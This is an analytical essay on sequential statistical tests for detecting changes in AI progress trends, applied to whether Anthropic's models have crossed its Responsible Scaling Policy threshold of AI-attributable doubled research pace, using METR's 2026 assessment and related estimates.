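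Somebody who keeps making fair bets without borrowing is unlikely to become rich. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise:

P(Eₙ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α if the null is true

With α at 5%, the forecaster can reject the old trend as soon as the bettor's $1 reaches $20. In the table of invented quarters, the bettor has $10.70 after the fifth quarter and $31.70 after the sixth. The false alarm rate can't exceed 5% even if the forecaster checks after every release, stops because a result seems newsworthy, or continues longer than planned.

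The threshold of 20 has a logarithm of 3.00, slightly above Wald's upper bound of 2.89. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a forecaster who commits to a last date for monitoring can use a threshold lower than 20. Continuing past that date with the lower threshold may raise the false alarm rate above 5%.

Ramdas and colleagues also show that a weighted average of e-processes is an e-process, if the analyst chooses the weights before seeing the data. A forecaster who wants to test for both slowdowns and accelerations can bet 50 cents on growth of 7.5 points a year and 50 cents on growth of 22.5. After a slowdown, the 50 cents bet on slower growth has to grow about 40-fold to bring the total to $20, so detection takes about 1.6 quarters longer than if the forecaster had bet the whole dollar on a slowdown.

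Averaging also works for tests on different series, even if their errors are correlated, but multiplying their results generally requires the tests to be independent. This matters for the ECI and the time horizon because they cover many of the same models. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change* (Groen, Kapetanios and Price, 2009) reports that monitoring several series together can also detect a break faster if they all break at the same time.

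An ordinary e-process has the same weakness as Wald's log ratio when the break comes late, because the bettor may have lost most of the money by then. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a version for changes at an unknown date. Raising an alarm when this version reaches 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α observations before a false alarm. With α at 5% and quarterly data, the guaranteed average is only five years (20 quarters), so the forecaster would probably choose a smaller α.

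### When the assumptions fail

These guarantees depend on the model of the noise. If the true standard deviation of quarterly gains is 3 points instead of the assumed 2, large deviations are more common and the bets are no longer fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 while the trend holds rises from about 3% to about 18%.

Autocorrelation has a similar effect. If gains follow the first-order model with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring quarters, the long-run variance triples. A forecaster who ignored this would get several times the intended number of false alarms. Using the larger variance brings the false-alarm rate roughly back to the intended level but cuts the evidence from each quarter to a third, so the average delay in detecting a halving rises from 5.4 quarters to about 16, or four years.

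The correlation could also be negative. If each score contains an independent measurement error, an inflated score makes one quarter's gain too large and the next too small. Such errors cancel out over time, and a test that allows for them would detect a slowdown sooner.

A sequential test also needs past observations to stay fixed, but ECI scores keep changing. The forecaster could record each quarter's gain once, taking the starting and ending scores from the same edition of the index, and leave it unchanged. Measuring gains by quarter also keeps a cluster of small releases from counting as several observations.

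None of the tests on gains can immediately distinguish a single quarter without gains from a slower trend. Such a quarter raises the log ratio by 1.32, almost halfway to Wald's upper bound, and it takes three normal quarters to cancel the increase. If several companies held back AI models at the same time, the test could signal a halving before growth resumed. The forecaster could reduce this risk by allowing for announced pauses in the statistical model, as described for the pauses of 2026, provided the forecaster sets the rule for doing so beforehand.

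### Choosing error rates by their cost

In his abstract, Wald leaves the error rates to the investigator, who decides which risks of a wrong decision are acceptable and need not use the conventional 5%. For the same index and 90% power, Wald's formula gives an average delay of 5.4 quarters at a 5% false alarm rate, 4.0 quarters at 10%, and 8.7 quarters at 1%.

The software company SAS lists three ways to design a CUSUM. The designer can start from the average times to an alarm, from error probabilities, or from economic costs. Costs are the most natural starting point if somebody will act on the alarm. Suppose that growth halves about once in ten years, and measure all costs in quarters of delay. The average yearly cost is then

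cost = F/(years between false alarms) + 0.1 × delay

where F is the cost of one false alarm. The CUSUM thresholds above give these results:

| Average time to a false alarm | F = 1 | F = 5 | F = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.56 | 1.36 | 4.36 |
| 10 years | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.48 |
| 28 years | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| 100 years | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.16 |

If a false alarm is no worse than one quarter of delay, the forecaster should accept one about every five years. If it is as bad as 20 quarters of delay, the strictest of these thresholds results in the least total harm. A company that would cancel a data centre after a mistaken report of a slowdown has a high F. A government that only needs to start a review after a possible acceleration has a low F, because the review would do little harm and late preparation could do a lot. The same organization may therefore want different thresholds for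 slowdowns and accelerations.

Some statisticians reject error rates as a way of interpreting data. *Sequential Medical Trials* (Anscombe, 1963) argued that analysts should use the likelihood instead. On this view, the number of looks doesn't change what the data mean, so a likelihood ratio of 18 multiplies the odds of a slowdown by 18 whether the analyst looked once or every week. A prior probability of 20% becomes 82%, and acting on it is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a missed break.

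Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned looks don't affect a Bayesian analysis whose prior states what the analyst believed before seeing any data. But they warn of problems with convenient default priors, especially when the null covers many possible distributions. AI forecasters also disagree widely about the prior, so two of them could draw opposite conclusions from the same likelihood ratio. A limit on false alarms doesn't depend on anyone's prior, so it is more useful for a public rule that believers and sceptics must both accept in advance.

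### Concluding that the trend holds

A stopping rule that can only reject the trend can never conclude that the trend has held. If an e-process stays below $20 for five years, growth may never have slowed, or the test may have been too weak to detect a slowdown. Sceptics can always say that the break will show up in the next few models.

Wald's lower bound solves part of this problem by letting the test end with the conclusion that the trend holds. If growth stays at 15 points a year, the test ends this way in at least 95% of cases. The average test lasts 4.5 quarters by the simple formula, or about 6 after correcting for overshoot. After concluding that the trend holds, the forecaster can stop or start a new test for later breaks.

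That conclusion means only that the data fit the old pace better than a halving. If growth has fallen to 11.25 points a year, 75% of the old pace, the log ratio does not tend to move in either direction. The test would run for about 7 quarters by the simple formula, then declare a halving 44% of the time and an unchanged trend 56% of the time. To detect a moderate slowdown, a forecaster has to choose an alternative closer to the null and wait longer for a result.

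A confidence sequence shows this limit. It gives a confidence interval after each observation, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true growth rate. After eight quarters, an ordinary interval for the yearly growth rate of this index would extend 5.5 points on either side of the estimate, while one standard confidence sequence would extend 8.6 points. The forecaster could decide in advance to conclude that the trend holds once the whole interval lies above some minimum. If the minimum were 11.25 points a year, reaching that conclusion would typically take about ten years of data, even if growth were exactly 15 points a year.

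### Sequential tests in AI research

No one appears to have published a sequential test of AI progress itself. The rule that Ho and colleagues used to flag accelerations came closest, but its false alarm rate averaged 38%. Epoch AI's later comparison of curves used data that were already complete, so it wasn't a stopping rule.

Researchers have proposed sequential methods for related problems. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an operator could convert a deployed model's behaviour into a stream of scores and raise an alarm when their distribution changes. This would detect changes in the behaviour of that one system, not in how fast new models improve. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that nobody had applied tests whose guarantees hold at any stopping time to the evidence used in governance.

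Analysts keep updating slope estimates as models arrive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic rose from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold when METR included newer, unreleased models. An ordinary 95% interval around such a ratio is valid for a single analysis planned in advance. A company that checks the ratio after every model and will act when it crosses a threshold needs an interval or threshold that allows for all the checks.

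## Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic has written a criterion for a break into company policy, whereas the forecasters in the earlier sections could choose their own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy links the company's safety measures to what its models can do. One of the policy's thresholds is "dramatic acceleration", a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. The worry is that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors and produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

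The threshold requires that progress be at least twice as fast as before, that AI caused the doubling, and that the faster pace lasts. A slope ratio measures only how much faster progress has become.

### How Anthropic measured its own pace

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The reviewers thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

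Benchmark scores offer a more direct measure. Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it fitted a straight line to the scores of the eight Anthropic models, up to Opus 4.6, that had set a company record. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced shortly before, scored 5.8 points above the line, equal to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, within the usual scatter.

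Opus 4.7 had no effect on Anthropic's slope ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher and only record-setting models count. An unusually strong model steepens the line after the break, and a weaker model released soon afterwards can't flatten it.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

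Several estimates followed in the autumn. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave two of them in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks.

| Where the estimate appeared | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Below 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
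| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 |

These figures don't show the pace rising from 1.5 to 1.9 in a few weeks. "At least 1.5" is compatible with 1.9, and METR got a higher number than the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The August figures also concern how much AI sped up the research, whereas METR's 1.9 compares the growth of benchmark scores before and after a date, whatever the cause.

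### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and historical data on the efficiency of training methods. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

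METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It placed the breakpoint at October 2025 and estimated that AECI scores had since grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier slope was 13.6 points a year, so the new one would be about 26. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

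Unreleased models extend the series closer to the present. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. An analyst has to date these models the same way as the older ones. Suppose released models usually come out two months after training ends. If the analyst dates them by release but dates the internal models by the end of training, a gain that took 14 months appears to have taken 12, and a true ratio of 1.6 looks like 1.9.

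The result also depends on the breakpoint. Anthropic's line for the Opus 4.7 comparison included models up to February 2026, whereas METR's earlier period ended in October 2025. A strong model released between those dates would raise the old slope in Anthropic's calculation and the new slope in METR's. If METR chose October after seeing the scores, the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, for the reasons given for the 2024 break in the ECI.

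METR tried other ways of analysing the data and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If correcting understated scores raised Anthropic's old growth rate by 20%, its ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

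Most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it reflects doubts that the AECI's error bars can't capture. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates gains in real-world impact.

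Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to thezvi, the full report ran to about 100 pages. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't check how METR got from a statistical estimate of 1.9 to an overall judgment of about 2, though the conclusion may still be right. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another team might have read it differently.

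### Testing for a doubling

Most tests in the earlier sections checked whether a slope had changed at all, which for a slope ratio means testing against 1. Anthropic's threshold requires a test against 2, and the same interval gives a different result.

| Claim | Where the 95% interval must lie | Does 1.5 to 2.8 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has sped up | Entirely above 1 | Yes |
| The pace has at least doubled | Entirely above 2 | No |
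| The pace has not doubled | Entirely below 2 | No |

METR's estimate is good evidence that progress has accelerated, if the method is sound, but it doesn't show whether the pace has doubled. Reporting that the ratio is "not significantly above 2" would be true but misleading, because it is not significantly below 2 either.

METR's interval runs from 79% to 147% of the estimate. With the same relative precision, the estimate would have to exceed 2.5 for the whole interval to lie above 2, or be below 1.4 for the whole interval to lie below 2. Any estimate between 1.4 and 2.5 would be inconclusive.

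If the true ratio is close to the threshold, more data will only slowly show which side it is on. Showing that a ratio of 1.9 is below 2 would require the upper part of the interval to shrink to about an eighth of its present width on a logarithmic scale. Because a slope's standard error is inversely proportional to the record's length raised to the power 3/2, this would take a record about four times as long, or roughly four years from October 2025. In practice it would take even longer, since data from after the break don't reduce the uncertainty about the old slope.

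An analyst with no prior opinion can still put the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 at about 40%, assuming the interval describes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that is wider on the upper side. But according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A forecaster who had expected 1.2, and trusted that as much as the new estimate, would now expect about 1.5, the geometric mean of the two.

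### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A breakpoint shows when growth changed but doesn't identify the cause. Growth could also have sped up that year because Anthropic hired more researchers, obtained better data or found a better training method without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the main alternative explanations, was not the cause. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounts for a majority of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this figure a guess with substantial uncertainty.

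Converting the 80% into a multiple requires a definition of "attributable". A slope ratio of 1.9 means progress is 90% faster than before. If AI supplied 80% of the increase, it added 72% of the old pace, so the AI-attributable multiple is 1.72. AI 2027's forecasters also estimated a factor of 1.7 from METR's findings. Other definitions give somewhat lower values. In the table, r is the slope ratio and s is AI's share, here 0.8.

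| Meaning of "attributable" | Formula | Multiple if r = 1.9 | r needed for a multiple of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplied a share s of the extra pace | 1 + s(r − 1) | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| AI supplied a share s of the growth in log r | rˢ | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Present pace divided by the pace without AI | r / [1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)] | 1.61 | 2.67 |

The last definition is the closest to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers lose access to AI. Its multiple also depends on how much AI already helped before October 2025. If AI had already made the old pace 10% faster, the multiple rises from 1.61 to 1.74.

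With METR's central estimate, the first multiple would be 1.9 even if AI caused the entire acceleration, so it cannot reach 2. But all three required ratios lie inside the 95% interval. If AI's share is exactly 80%, the chance that the AI-attributable multiple exceeds 2 is about 20% by the first definition and 4% by the last, using the same bell curve as before. Whoever applies the threshold should therefore choose the definition before estimating the ratio.

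Direct evidence of AI's contribution is harder to interpret than the benchmark scores. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

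Another estimate uses the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. In one common type of model, output is proportional to code^a × other work^(1−a), where a measures the importance of code. If a is one third, eight times as much code with no change in other work doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. The conclusion depends on code quality staying the same. If half of the new code adds nothing, the gain in this example falls to 1.6-fold.

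The pace of progress depends on compute for experiments and training as well as on researchers' output, so even a correct estimate of that output would not be enough to determine the pace. If the pace rises with the square root of research effort, doubling every researcher's output speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.4. Self-reports and lines of code can therefore support the claim that AI is part of the cause of faster progress, but they can't show whether AI has multiplied the pace by 1.7 or by 2.

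### One jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

Some sceptics accept that Anthropic's scores rose unusually fast but think this was a level shift, in which Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and progress before and after it followed the old slope. Opus 4.7 scored near the old line, which is consistent with this view. But that isn't strong evidence, because Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that any help from the stronger model would have had little time to affect it.

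A single jump can produce much of the measured acceleration. Suppose the AECI rose steadily by 13.6 points a year, except for a permanent jump of 5.8 points in April 2026, halfway through the year METR examined. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from October 2025 to October 2026 would rise by 22.3 points a year. The slope ratio would be 1.6, inside METR's 95% interval, even though the underlying slope did not change.

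The latest models best distinguish the two explanations. If there was a single jump, a model from October 2026 should lie about 6 points above the extended old line. If growth has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, it should lie about 12 points above. thezvi considers the sceptics' reading defensible for the public models but thinks the internal models' scores rule it out. Those scores are the best reason to prefer a change of slope, but they come from a few models that outsiders can't test.

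Later data would also help distinguish the explanations. If there was only one jump, the slope ratio would fall to about 1.2 by October 2027 as more observations accumulated on the old slope, whereas it would stay near 1.9 if progress had truly accelerated. An analyst could remove the jump without waiting by estimating the slope only from models that came after Mythos Preview. But those models cover only half a year, and halving the window nearly triples the standard error.

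The meaning of "sustained" therefore affects the verdict as much as the choice of 2 does. If one year with two years' worth of progress is enough, a large jump can cross the threshold. If the faster pace has to continue after the jump, the test should exclude the jump and use a minimum period fixed in advance. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of them changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in its conclusion. The lack of evidence for bottlenecks makes a lasting acceleration more plausible, but the acceleration would still have to be observed.

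### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the threshold has probably been crossed. She reached this view by comparing her colleagues' report on their investigation with Anthropic's policy. METR's separate assessment of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time.

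Anthropic said in August that AI's contribution was below a factor of 2. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, did not repeat this when METR's assessment appeared. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis and where the company stood relative to the policy.

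On the published figures, the chance that the total pace has doubled is close to even, and a doubling attributable to AI is less likely than not. Whether Anthropic has to act depends on the burden of proof, because METR's interval for the multiple includes 2. Anthropic has to act if its policy requires action unless it can show that the multiple is below 2, but it can continue as before if the policy requires action only once somebody has shown that the multiple is above 2.

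The second rule works poorly as an early warning. If the true slope ratio were 2.5, an estimate as precise as METR's would place the whole interval above 2 only about half the time, so the company would often miss a clear crossing, even without having to establish how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The people with the best data would also have a reason to leave the estimate imprecise, since a wider interval would postpone the obligation.

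A better rule would compare the harm of missing a crossing with the harm of a false alarm. If the chance of a crossing is 20%, acting is worthwhile when a missed crossing would be more than four times as harmful as a false alarm. At 40%, it only has to be more than 1.5 times as harmful. Reviewing safeguards early because of a false alarm would do much less harm than halting development, so Anthropic could reasonably use a low standard of proof for a review and a higher one for a halt. It should also decide in advance how to handle repeated estimates.

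McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument for withholding the training methods. It is weaker for the inputs to the test, such as the dates and scores of older internal models. Outsiders need these to recalculate a slope, and they reveal little about how Anthropic built the models.

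### What public data can show

Public data don't show a second acceleration as large as the one METR found. The acceleration Epoch AI found came with reasoning models, which appeared a year before METR's breakpoint. The highest ECI score rose about 12 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is still about 14 points a year.

This is consistent with METR's estimate, because the ECI record covers the whole industry. A company that is catching up with its competitors can speed up without making the frontier advance faster. If Anthropic started a year 6 points behind the leader and caught up while the leader gained 14, its own score would rise by 20, about 1.4 times a previous pace of 14 points a year.

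METR's time horizon offers little independent confirmation of an acceleration. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at 50% success, well within the error band, and on or slightly below it at 80%. He estimated Mythos's horizon from the correlation between time horizons and Anthropic's index, so the estimate will reflect any acceleration already in the index.

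Outsiders could eventually detect a sustained doubling from released models alone. If Anthropic always releases models a fixed time after finishing them, the public series has the same slope as the internal one but lags behind it. A growing delay makes the public slope too low. For example, if the delay rises from two months to six over a year, the models released that year represent only eight months of internal progress, and an internal slope ratio of 1.9 appears to the public as 1.3.
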